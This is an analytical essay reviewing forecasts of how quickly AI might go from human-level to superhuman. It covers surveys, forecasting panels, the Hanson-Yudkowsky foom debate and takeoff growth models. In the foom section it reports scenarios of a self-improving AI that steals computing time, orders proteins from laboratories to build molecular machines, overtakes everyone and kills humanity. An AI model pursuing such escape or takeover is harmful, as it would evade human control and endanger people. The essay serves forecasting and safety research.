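The explosion question shows the disagreement most clearly, because Grace and colleagues published the full distribution of answers for 2016. Of those who answered, 29% called the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 21% gave it about even odds (41–60%), and 50% called it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median answer was about even odds, but most respondents leaned one way or the other.

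### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*, a milestone it calls "full automation of labor". Occupations are made up of tasks, so once machines can do all tasks they should be able to do all occupations. But in 2023 the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first milestone by 2047 and of the second only by 2116, a gap of 69 years. The gap had been 104 years in the 2022 survey, and it was still 56 years in the latest one.

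Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they mention several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to consider four jobs and then name one that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of obstacles. People may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

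Respondents may instead have been thinking about when firms would *use* the machines, even though both questions included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption". Specialists make this mistake too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes full automation of labour as requiring "economic deployment", which that instruction excludes.

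This affects the transition estimates, because they all start from HLMI. "AI researcher" was one of the four jobs. In 2016, respondents' median estimates for automating it ranged from 80 years among those who had studied in Europe to about 124 among those who had studied in North America. The combined forecast for machines that could do every task, including AI research, was 45 years. Respondents who imagine HLMI as a machine that can't yet replace an AI researcher have a good reason to doubt that it would soon improve itself, and will give a low probability of a transition within two years. That reason doesn't apply to respondents who take the definition literally. The 10% may mix answers from both groups.

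Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for probabilities or dates. Half of the 2023 respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within fixed periods, which put the 50% point 34 years away. The transition question also used fixed periods, the format that gave later forecasts for HLMI. If the same bias applies there, asking "how many years after HLMI?" would have produced forecasts of a faster transition.

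The choice of scale can matter even more. In a study that Grace and colleagues cite, Karger and others found that college graduates' estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when the question included examples of very unlikely events. Müller and Bostrom's respondents chose from a menu in steps of 1%, so someone who agreed with Burfoot's 0.1% for a transition within days could only have entered 0% or 1%. Grace and colleagues point out that AI researchers may be less suggestible than graduates in general. Still, the surveys are better evidence that most researchers thought a two-year transition unlikely than that its probability is 10% and not, say, 3%.

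### Forecasting panels

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began monthly surveys about AI of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and members of the public, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In the first results, announced in *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures by itself.

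A reader objected to treating these figures as probabilities, because the experts had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the *best match* for reality. A forecaster who is sure that 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid would answer 23%. So would a forecaster who sees a 23% chance that everyone will call it rapid and a 77% chance that nobody will. But the first gives almost no chance to an unmistakably rapid future. The reader also complained that "slow" would be the best match even if progress stopped altogether, so the answers couldn't show how many experts expected less progress than the slow scenario describes.

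In reply, Connacher Murphy agreed that the report's figures needed the words "best matching" and promised to add them. Another commenter thought the mistake was minor, arguing that more experts would have favored the slow scenario if they had found even that too ambitious. The critic answered that the same argument could defend a badly worded question whatever the results were. One of the panel's forecasters then admitted that he had misunderstood the question. The critic was right about the wording, though this doesn't show that a better question would have produced a much lower number.

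Even with perfect wording, the 23% figure would combine the chance that very capable AI arrives by the scenario's 2030 deadline with the chance that it improves quickly, so it would not estimate how long the transition takes. The panel's forecasts for METR's benchmark, which measures how long a software task AI can complete, are about when AI will get close to human level at one kind of work, not how long the transition will take. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of general forecasting, said 2028.

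A pilot study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* addresses the question more directly. It asked for the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. Specialists in forecasting AI gave a median of 20% and superforecasters gave 8%. For scenarios in which AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the superforecasters' figure more than doubled to 18%, though they still thought the acceleration unlikely. In a separate study, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks sooner than experts did. Unless their views changed between the two studies, they expected AI to reach that ability relatively early but doubted that progress would accelerate so much.

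Some researchers think human-level AI already exists. In *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the Romanian site Playtech reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news outlet Cybernews. Of these, 22.3% said that AI at least as capable as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks already existed, while only 5.9% said the same of AI considerably better than the best human experts. At least 16% therefore believed that human-level AI had arrived and superhuman AI had not. On their view, the two years in the survey question have already begun. The poll was small and had no question about how long superhuman AI would take to follow.

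## The view that hours or days could be enough

Few of the people Kruel interviewed gave a probability close to Nilsson's 50% for a transition lasting days. The best-known case for such a fast transition comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute. In 2008 he debated it with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their posts and a live debate from 2011. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

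In the live debate, Yudkowsky summed up his scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". In it, a small team combines some deep insights of its own with published research and builds an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. An intelligence explosion follows, and the AI overtakes everyone else. The transition in this scenario is both fast and local, but it could be one without the other. If AI everywhere went from human-level to superhuman in the same week, the transition would be extremely fast even though no project had pulled ahead. Much of Hanson's case was against a local transition, so not all of it bears on how long the transition would take.

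### The loop that evolution left open

Yudkowsky starts from optimisation, his term for the ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Someone who puts car parts together at random will almost never get a vehicle, while an engineer reliably will. Natural selection and human intelligence both optimise in this sense, and both are separate from what they produce. Natural selection produced cats, but cats don't improve natural selection. Human brains produced science, and each discovery helps with the next, but scientists have the same kind of brain as the first farmers.

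Yudkowsky argued that history sped up on the few occasions when the process of improvement itself changed, as when sex changed how natural selection works, and writing and science changed how people think. But he thought writing and science had only a shallow effect on the brain itself, since no training in rational thinking can yet turn a randomly chosen person into Einstein. An AI that could rewrite its own reasoning, by contrast, could improve every part of itself that does the improving.

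Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), one of the posts in the debate, compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. With a constant investment, returns grow in a straight line, y = mt. If the returns go back into the investment, then

dy/dt = my, which gives y = e^(mt).

At 5% a year, $100 earns $500 over a century if the owner spends the interest each year. If she reinvests it, she ends up with about $13,000.

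One reader pointed out that m can take any value, so the equation allows slow compound growth as well as fast, and asked why Yudkowsky didn't estimate it. But Yudkowsky was predicting more than compound growth. Computers had improved exponentially while humans did the research, and he thought it would be odd for that curve to keep its shape once the computers did the research themselves. He expected that either the improvements would fail to produce further improvements and the process would die out, or it would accelerate rapidly. A gentle rise, he argued, would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

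In what Yudkowsky's 2013 paper calls an "intelligence fizzle", an AI's gains grow only with the logarithm of the work it puts in. With 1,000 units of work it gains log₁₀(1,000) = 3 units. If it adds those 3 to its effort, the gain rises to log₁₀(1,003), or about 3.0013, and the next round raises it by less than a millionth of a unit. At the other extreme, the AI can reinvest its gains at once, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. It rewrites its software and buys or steals computing time. By the time those gains run out, it is clever enough to design proteins, which it orders from laboratories by email and uses to build molecular machines and faster processors. Some of those laboratories advertised delivery in 72 hours, so even in this scenario the last stages would take days.

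Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that an explosion is more likely than a fizzle. The human brain is about three times as large as that of a standard primate our size, and its prefrontal cortex is six times as large. Natural selection took roughly five million years to make our ancestors' brains five times bigger. If each gain in intelligence had needed exponentially more work than the last, the later stages should have taken far longer than the earlier ones, and he says they didn't. He admits that this summary is "incredibly oversimplified". The practical results were huge, and smaller brains can't be added together to get them, so four chimpanzees can't do what one human can.

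He concludes that diminishing returns don't set in before human level. More tentatively, he suggests that there may be a threshold where a few last changes make a mind far more powerful. He calls the evidence for a threshold only a light suggestion, because humans and chimpanzees separated long enough ago for many complicated changes to build up. He adds that early humans may have become more curious rather than more capable, in which case AI need not make a similar jump.

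### Hanson's objections

Returns might stay high until human level and fall soon afterwards. Yudkowsky thought they wouldn't fall then, because human thinking has so many visible flaws that an AI could pass us just by correcting them. He said scientists spend most of their thought on false leads and silly ideas, and that cutting these out would make the thinking part of science at least a thousand times faster. But experiments would take as long as before. If a project spends half its time on thinking and half on experiments, even infinitely fast thinking can only make it twice as fast.

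Hanson agreed that evolution had probably left large improvements to find, but denied that this made them easy to find in quick succession. He replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

Hanson also doubted that a small group could outrun the world by improving its own tools. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience of a thousand the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson argued that good tools take thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the feedback from Engelbart's tools was too weak, because a mouse makes an engineer's work a little easier without improving his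 brain.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the size of the leap. Hanson estimated that an AI going from unimportant to world-dominating in a week would have to grow by twenty orders of magnitude. That is about 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours, far faster than anything in economic history. Yudkowsky instead expected people to spend some years bringing the AI to a critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had advanced nanotechnology. To do that in a week, it would still have to double every 8 to 25 hours.

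The most revealing exchange was about history. Hanson argued that if changes to the optimising process matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did, but he found the three jumps roughly equal. When Yudkowsky protested that Hanson was reading too much into his theory, Hanson asked why anyone should expect the next such change to cause a speedup if earlier ones hadn't caused the past speedups. Five months later, Yudkowsky answered that growth is a poor measure of optimisation, because a wolf that hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy can leave the world with fewer wolves. Hanson's argument was still stronger. If growth records can't test the theory, they can't support it either, so the theory depends mostly on the argument from brains.

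### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's 2014 book offers a formula that separates two of the things Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of well-directed effort that people and machines put into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose that "intelligence" doubles each time researchers put in a fixed number of years of work, and that an AI can do the same work as a human researcher.

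| Researchers, human or AI | Researcher-years per doubling | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 6 months |
| 1,000 | 50 | 18 days |
| 1,000 | 500 | 6 months |
| 100 | 1 | Under 4 days |

In the second row, the AI does the work of 900 researchers, so progress is ten times as fast. In the third, the problems are also ten times as hard, so the speedup disappears. The last row has the shortest time even though AI gives no help, because the system is so easy to improve. Yudkowsky expects optimisation power to rise sharply, whereas Hanson expects many difficult problems to remain.

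The formula doesn't show which row describes the real world. It also treats effort as interchangeable, as if 36,500 people could do in a day what 100 people do in a year. Researchers have since tried to estimate both quantities using data and models of research growth, and their results mostly suggest longer transitions.

### What digital minds could do that brains can't

A LessWrong commenter objected to Kruel's question about human-level AI, arguing that the world already has plenty of agents with professional human-level competence and that progress with them "just isn't that fast". The usual reply is that a digital mind of equal ability would have advantages that no human professional has.

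Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 chapter lists seven advantages a digital mind could have over a human one. It can use more computing hardware than fits in a skull. Its signals can travel much faster than those in nerves, which reach at most about 75 metres a second, and it can run long chains of reasoning steps quickly. People can copy it, along with its skills, as long as they have machines to run the copies. They, or the AI itself, can edit its code and observe the effects. Its copies can share the same goals, and it can avoid some of the biases in human reasoning.

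Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* contrasts the five million years that brains took to grow fivefold with an AI that spreads onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. It also compares neurons, which fire about 100 times a second at best, with a 2008 processor, which runs at two billion cycles a second. In one week, such a processor gets through about 10¹⁵ sequential steps, which would take a neuron some 380,000 years. This is partly why Yudkowsky doesn't regard a week as a short time for an AI, but the comparison overstates the machine's advantage. As another reader objected, the brain has billions of neurons working at once, so it can do a great deal every second without a fast clock.

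A third reader, writing as luzr, questioned whether an AI could edit itself usefully. He suspected that its code would be short and already well optimised, and that most of the mind would be a vast number of learned values that not even the AI could read. This describes today's neural networks rather well. Another commenter replied that an AI doesn't have to edit itself if it can write a better successor. That's true, but the successor would have to be trained, which takes weeks or months for the largest models. Several generations couldn't be trained within days unless training became much faster.

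The economic objection, which Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, associates with Paul Christiano, is that developers can use these advantages before AI reaches human level, making up for poor reasoning with more hardware, speed and copies. The first AI to reach human level would do so only because it already had these advantages, so it would have less left to gain. Byrnes replies that this can't apply to every advantage. Gradual progress would require some obstacle that developers can remove only slowly, and he can't see what that would be.

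### A jump without self-modification

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, thinks the transition could be very short even if the AI never changed its own code. He thinks large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will never become superhuman. He expects somebody to discover a different learning method, a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" like the one in the human cortex.

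His main evidence is the brain. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units built on roughly the same plan, and the instructions for making it must fit in a fairly small genome. With this one brain design, people invented farming, computers and rockets, although evolution had prepared them for none of these. So at least one compact and very general learning method exists, and after decades of work nobody knows how it operates.

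Byrnes then estimates that "maybe 0–30 person-years" of research, or at most 15 people working for two years, would separate the first clearly promising AI of this kind from one that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He says the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* has millions of person-years of research between the same two points. He also guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run and train a human-level AI, and that training to adult level would take a couple of weeks.

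The small numbers come from a difference in how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models imitate human writing, which makes them useful early, but Byrnes believes it also keeps them from getting far beyond existing human knowledge. He expects an AI that works everything out for itself to look unimpressive for a long time, and by the time it could do anything that language models couldn't, its developers would have solved most of the hard problems. He compares it with DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned to play games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, and making it far better takes little more. But AlphaZero could play millions of games and got an exact result after each one, while someone trying to start a company or find a new law of physics gets slower and much less reliable feedback.

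In Bostrom's terms, Byrnes claims that recalcitrance will be low, as in the last row of the table. He doesn't deny that AI could also improve itself, but he thinks Yudkowsky stresses this too much. In his view, an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already be good at everything else, so "the critical and controversial part" would be over before the self-improvement loop began.

One objection is that someone would have found such a valuable method by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but he points to wheels on suitcases, which could have been invented much earlier, and to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that remains unsolved despite a $1 million prize. A stronger objection is that the cortex shows that the method exists, but not that 30 person-years would be enough to get from a promising version to a superhuman one. Byrnes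 expects that once researchers understand the brain in outline, some 100,000 neuroscience papers will help them with any remaining difficulties. Yet many technologies worked in principle long before they worked well, and his failure to think of an obstacle is only weak evidence that there won't be one.

### Which probabilities, and from where

Supporters of this view have mostly avoided numbers, and their clocks start at different points.

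| Author | Starting point | Length | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | AI that can do AI theory, perhaps below human level | Weeks or hours | "Likely" |
| Hanson, 2011 | A weak AI in one project | "A short time" | "A small chance" |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012 | Human-level AI | Not stated | "A good chance" |
| Byrnes, 2025 | A new kind of AI, just before it shows promise | 0–2 years | No figure; doesn't rule out a week |

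The commenter who objected to Kruel's question also noticed that it didn't match Yudkowsky's claim. Kruel asked about an AI that started at professional human level. Yudkowsky had predicted a fast rise "at some point" in AI development, when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. He expected that to happen at about human level or earlier. If the rise began well below human level, the transition from human-level to superhuman AI would be only the last part of it. Byrnes also starts counting before human level. On his view the transition can't take more than two years and could take much less, provided that the new kind of AI he describes is the first to reach human level.

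Yudkowsky refused to predict the exact speed, because bottlenecks, lucky insights and sudden gains in hardware would make any model unreliable. A reader replied that in that case he couldn't rule out six months. Yudkowsky compared his position to that of an astronomer who may not know exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go but can estimate the size of the small region of space it must pass through to hit the Earth. He argued that for a fast processor, everything from a week to a century is a narrow range, so an AI would probably take either much less than a week or much more than a century.

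The comparison works only if an AI's speed has little to do with ours, which the same reader doubted. Humans would do all the early work on the AI, and it would depend on the human economy for its parts, so one would expect it to begin on human timescales. Yudkowsky didn't insist on hours or weeks, and wrote in December 2008 that a foom lasting two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and still give 90% to Kruel's five-year window and only 5% to the window of days, as Demski did in his second answer.

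### Does gradual progress count against it?

AI progress since 2020 looks little like the brain-in-a-basement scenario. Large companies have improved language models step by step, using enormous amounts of text and computing power. Byrnes reports that most AI safety researchers now place that scenario somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified".

Ordinary progress so far doesn't falsify this view, because Yudkowsky expected years of it before the critical point. In 2021 he still thought the world economy would keep growing at about 5% a year until a superhuman AI suddenly killed everyone. But in 2008 he also wrote that intelligence was mostly a matter of architecture and deep insights, and that a well-designed mind would need less data and computation than a human. The most capable AI so far has needed vastly more text than any person could read. He can still argue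 that these systems are badly designed and that a better one would take off, but the path he described now looks less likely.

The critical point must also be higher than some people may have expected. As Genewein and colleagues report, AI can already construct new mathematical proofs and rewrite very large programs, and no explosion has followed. Someone might once have given the foom theory even odds and thought that, if it was true, there was a 50% chance of an explosion before AI got this far. By her estimates, the lack of an explosion is half as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, so her odds should fall from 1:1 to 1:2, and her probability from 50% to 33%. Someone who had placed the critical point higher should lower her probability less.

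Hanson's expectations haven't fared especially well either. He thought human-level machines might well come from scanning and copying human brains, a technology that has advanced far more slowly than machine learning. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, writes that the case for gradual progress has since been taken up by Christiano, who still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one, so a takeoff could be fast by his definition and still last many months rather than hours or days.

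Language models are weaker evidence about Byrnes's version, since he expects superhuman AI to come from brain-like AI instead. In a note from July 2026, he adds that language models have improved in many small steps largely because they depend on data and computing power, a dependence brain-like AI wouldn't share. His view is hard to test in advance because he expects brain-like AI to look unimportant until two years or less before it becomes superhuman. But he would be wrong if language models themselves became superhuman through steady improvement, and he thinks we will find out "quite soon".

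## The view that it would take months to a few years

Yudkowsky thought that the ability of a self-improving AI would rise gently only if diminishing returns had exactly the right strength. Several researchers have since tried to estimate that strength, using models that economists developed for ordinary research. Most of their central estimates for the transition from human-level to superhuman AI lie between months and a few years, though they also give substantial probability to longer transitions.

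*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) starts with a toy example in which one AI can do every task in AI research and writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is efficient enough for the same computers to run two AIs. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last because the number of papers needed triples while the number of AIs only doubles.

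If the number of papers rises by just half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and then a little over one month. Even an endless series of these doublings would take only eight months in total. Eth and Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion, because better software is enough to keep speeding up progress without new hardware. They call the case where progress slows a "fizzle".

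### The growth equation

The general version of the model follows software efficiency, S, which is the amount of useful work AI can do with a given amount of computing power. It assumes that

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

where R is research effort and a is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how well extra researchers add up. If λ is 1, doubling their number doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, progress becomes only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because the researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly the easy ideas run out.

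When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, R is proportional to S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. Replacing R with S gives

dS/dt = a′ · S^(1+λ−β)

where a′ is another constant. The growth rate, (dS/dt)/S, is then proportional to S^(λ−β). Each time S doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

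Modellers usually express this with the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research. It is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is the steady exponential growth that Yudkowsky considered unlikely.

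Take β = 1, a first doubling of three months, and ten doublings in all, which make S about a thousand times larger. If r = 1.2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, times as long as the one before. The first three last 3, 2.6 and 2.3 months, and the total is

3 × (1 − 0.87¹⁰) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 17 months.

If r = 0.8, each doubling takes 2^0.2 (about 1.15) times as long as the one before. The tenth takes more than ten months, and all ten take about five years. So this kind of fizzle can still bring a thousandfold improvement, whereas the kind Yudkowsky describes stops almost at once.

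The next table repeats the calculation for ten doublings with other first doubling times.

| First doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 60.5 months | 30 months | 17 months |
| 12 months | 20 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

Whether a forecast with a time window comes true depends as much on the initial speed of progress as on r, which determines whether progress accelerates. Progress can easily fit within Kruel's five-year window even if it slows down, as in the top left cell, and can miss it even if it speeds up, as in the bottom right.

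The number of doublings is also a guess, since nobody knows how much more efficient software must be before a human-level AI counts as superhuman. How much this matters depends on r. If the first doubling takes three months, going from ten doublings to twenty adds about four months at r = 1.2 and twenty years at r = 0.8. So two forecasters who define superhuman AI differently can still agree about the date if they both expect progress to accelerate, but not if they both expect it to slow down.

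### Estimating r from past research

Modellers can estimate r before AI does all the research, because the same equation should describe past research by humans. If S has grown at a steady rate, then R^λ · S^(−β) must have stayed constant, so λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of S. This means r, which is λ/β, equals the growth rate of efficiency (S) divided by the growth rate of research effort (R). If efficiency doubles every nine months while research effort doubles every eighteen, r is 2.

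Eth and Davidson collect estimates of this kind, most of them from the research group Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for a standard class of logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider the first estimate the most relevant to advanced AI. To measure research effort, Epoch counted authors who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. If the newer authors were less productive than the earlier ones, real effort grew more slowly than the count, and r would be higher than 1.4. The estimate for algorithms in general, which they put little trust in, compares efficiency gains of about 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and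 computer science degrees.

The 90% range for image recognition runs from well below 1, which implies a fizzle, to well above 1, which implies an explosion, so even the best of these data do not show whether the true value is above or below 1. The data also measure how much compute it takes to train a system to a given standard, whereas research effort in the growth equation rises because each AI takes less compute to run. Training and running efficiency have improved at similar rates in at least one case, image recognition, where OpenAI found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15.

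Eth and Davidson then adjust the figures by judgement. They think r could double because better training methods combine with later improvements, such as additional training on particular tasks and software that lets a model use tools. New capabilities might double it again, because AI has become useful mainly by doing new things rather than by doing old things more cheaply. These adjustments give a range of about 1 to 4. They reduce this to between 0.5 and 2, because the past gains came while computing power was growing quickly and might not have come without that growth.

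The adjustment for new capabilities is the hardest to check. In principle, a new capability "doubles" software if it adds as much useful thinking as a doubling of efficiency would. But OpenAI made ChatGPT by training an existing model to hold a conversation, and it's hard to say how many doublings that was worth. The range of 0.5 to 2 is centered on 1 in ratio terms, so these adjustments largely determine whether an explosion looks more or less likely than not.

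In a footnote, Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming fixed hardware and no social response that slows things down. They expect hardware to keep growing, which makes an intelligence explosion more likely than these figures suggest. They say they hesitated to give a number in case readers gave it too much weight. The estimate covers whether progress would accelerate, but not how long the transition would take.

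They also think progress could be fast without an explosion. They estimate that AI software has been doubling in efficiency about every six months, and that the doubling time could fall to a month or two soon after AI can do all AI research. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the first five doublings take roughly 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The software would then be about 30 times as efficient after ten months, even though each doubling takes longer than the one before.

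The same reasoning makes a transition of hours or days look difficult. If r is 3, well above their range, and λ is 1, as they set it, then β is one third and each doubling takes 63% as long as the last. Ten doublings would take about 80 days if the first took a month. For all ten to fit into a week, the first would have to take under three days, about 70 times as fast as the six months that Eth and Davidson estimate for recent progress. Yudkowsky's faster scenarios need either such a jump in speed at the start or a route to superhuman AI that takes far fewer doublings. Byrnes expects a new learning method to provide such a route.

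Steady growth in the past also lets us infer only the ratio of λ to β, not each exponent separately, and different pairs with the same ratio give different times for the ten doublings. The worked example with r = 1.2 used λ = 1.2 and β = 1. These values are convenient but imply that doubling the number of researchers *more* than doubles the speed of progress. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is still 1.2, but the ten doublings take 22 months instead of 17.

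### How a model produces a probability

Running the equation once gives a single estimate of how long the transition would take, so modellers use Monte Carlo sampling to get a probability. They choose a range for each input and decide how likely each part of the range is. A computer then picks a random value for every input according to those likelihoods, calculates the length of the transition, and repeats this thousands of times. If the transition takes five years or less in 4,000 out of 10,000 runs, the model gives that outcome a 40% probability.

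The table of first doubling times can serve as a very small simulation. If a forecaster considers its nine cells equally likely, she should put the probability of a transition within five years at 56%, because five of the nine finish by then. Another cell misses the window by two weeks, and changing its first doubling time from 3 months to 2.9 raises the probability to 67%. Such a small change would hardly matter in a simulation with thousands of runs spread over smooth ranges. But the result would still be only her own uncertainty about the inputs, converted into uncertainty about the length of the transition, rather than an observed frequency.

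She must also decide whether the inputs are correlated. In the table, one cell in nine, or 11%, gives a transition within six months. Suppose she thinks a high r always comes with a short first doubling, because both result from AI that is unusually good at research. Then only three cells remain possible: one month with r = 1.2, three months with r = 1, and twelve months with r = 0.8. The chance of a transition within six months triples to 33%, while the chance of one within five years rises only from 56% to 67%. Assumptions about correlation can therefore matter most for the shortest windows.

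Some of the inputs come from measurement and others almost entirely from judgement:

| Input | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|
| Past gains in software efficiency | Measured, mostly for training |
| Past growth in research effort | Counts of authors, jobs or degrees |
| How quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments | Extrapolated from its progress on other tasks |
| Value of new capabilities | Judgement |
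| Speed of progress once AI does all the research | Judgement |
| Distance to the limits of software | Interviews and judgement |
| How far skill at AI research carries over to other work | Very rough judgement |

The last four have no direct measurements behind them, and they are all about what happens around or after human level.

### From 20% of tasks to superhuman AI

Davidson (2023) developed the first detailed model of this kind in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. The model estimates how long it will take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

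Davidson's model divides AI research and chip research into many tasks. As AI takes over more of these tasks, software and hardware improve faster, which helps AI take over the rest. The main quantity is "effective compute", the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Davidson has to estimate how much more effective compute AI needs to do 100% of tasks than to do 20%, and a wider gap generally means a longer takeoff. Epoch AI programmed the model and ran its simulations, and *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Epoch AI, lets readers change the inputs.

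In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander reports that Davidson predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs and AI that can do 100%, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year later. Alexander had previously called such a takeoff "slow", but he came to agree with Davidson that this was the wrong word. He compared it to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but the descent is still fast and terrifying.

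The last step in Davidson's forecast, which takes under a year, is the closest match to the transition from human-level to superhuman AI. "Three years" is the wrong figure to quote for this transition because it covers the period from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks, which is well short of human level as usually defined, to AI that can do all of them, which has reached it. However, the model is least suited to the last step. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has built its own models, notes that Davidson's model continues past full automation of AI research but that he doesn't claim it was designed to describe that period well.

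### AI 2027 and its successor

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, together with a model of how long takeoff would last. It published a replacement for that model in December, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The change shows how much a probability can depend on a model's design.

The first model started from a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that can program as well as a company's best engineers but much faster and in many copies. The forecasters listed the milestones between that and superintelligence, and for each step guessed how long human researchers would need on their own and how many times faster AI would make the work. If people alone would need ten years for a step, and AI makes research 10 times as fast at the start of the step and 40 times as fast by the end, the step takes between three months and a year.

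Steps that no one has ever taken are hard to predict, so the forecasters extrapolated from the first one. They estimated how long humans would need to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that matches the best human researchers, worked out the diminishing returns this implied, and applied the result to some of the later steps. They now call this method crude. With its median inputs, each doubling of the speed of AI research progress took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. At that rate, an endless series of doublings would take only 3.3 times as long as the first.

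The new model drops the list of human-only times and treats AI research as a mixture of coding and "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. In its three stages, AI first takes over all the coding at a company, then matches the taste of the best human researcher, and finally improves itself without needing human researchers. Once coding is automatic, the company has more programmers than it can use, because it doesn't have enough computing power to run all their experiments. Further progress then depends more on whether AI's skill at choosing experiments improves faster than good ideas get harder to find.

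The forecasters base this estimate on how much more valuable the experiments chosen by top researchers are than those chosen by median researchers, how fast AI improves at research taste, and how fast ideas become harder to find. To estimate how fast research taste improves, they looked at how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability on various other measures. The progress was slower than the first model had implied, and they think this difference accounts for most of the change in results.

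With the median inputs of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, better taste alone no longer produces an explosion, because each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of the simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the first model. The new model also includes growth in computing power, which the first one left out. As a result, it gives less probability to both very short and very long takeoffs. New chips keep progress going when better taste alone can't.

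Lifland then adjusted the results for factors missing from the model. His probabilities are for the time from an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, to superintelligence. He defines superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional in virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Window | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's overall view |
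|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

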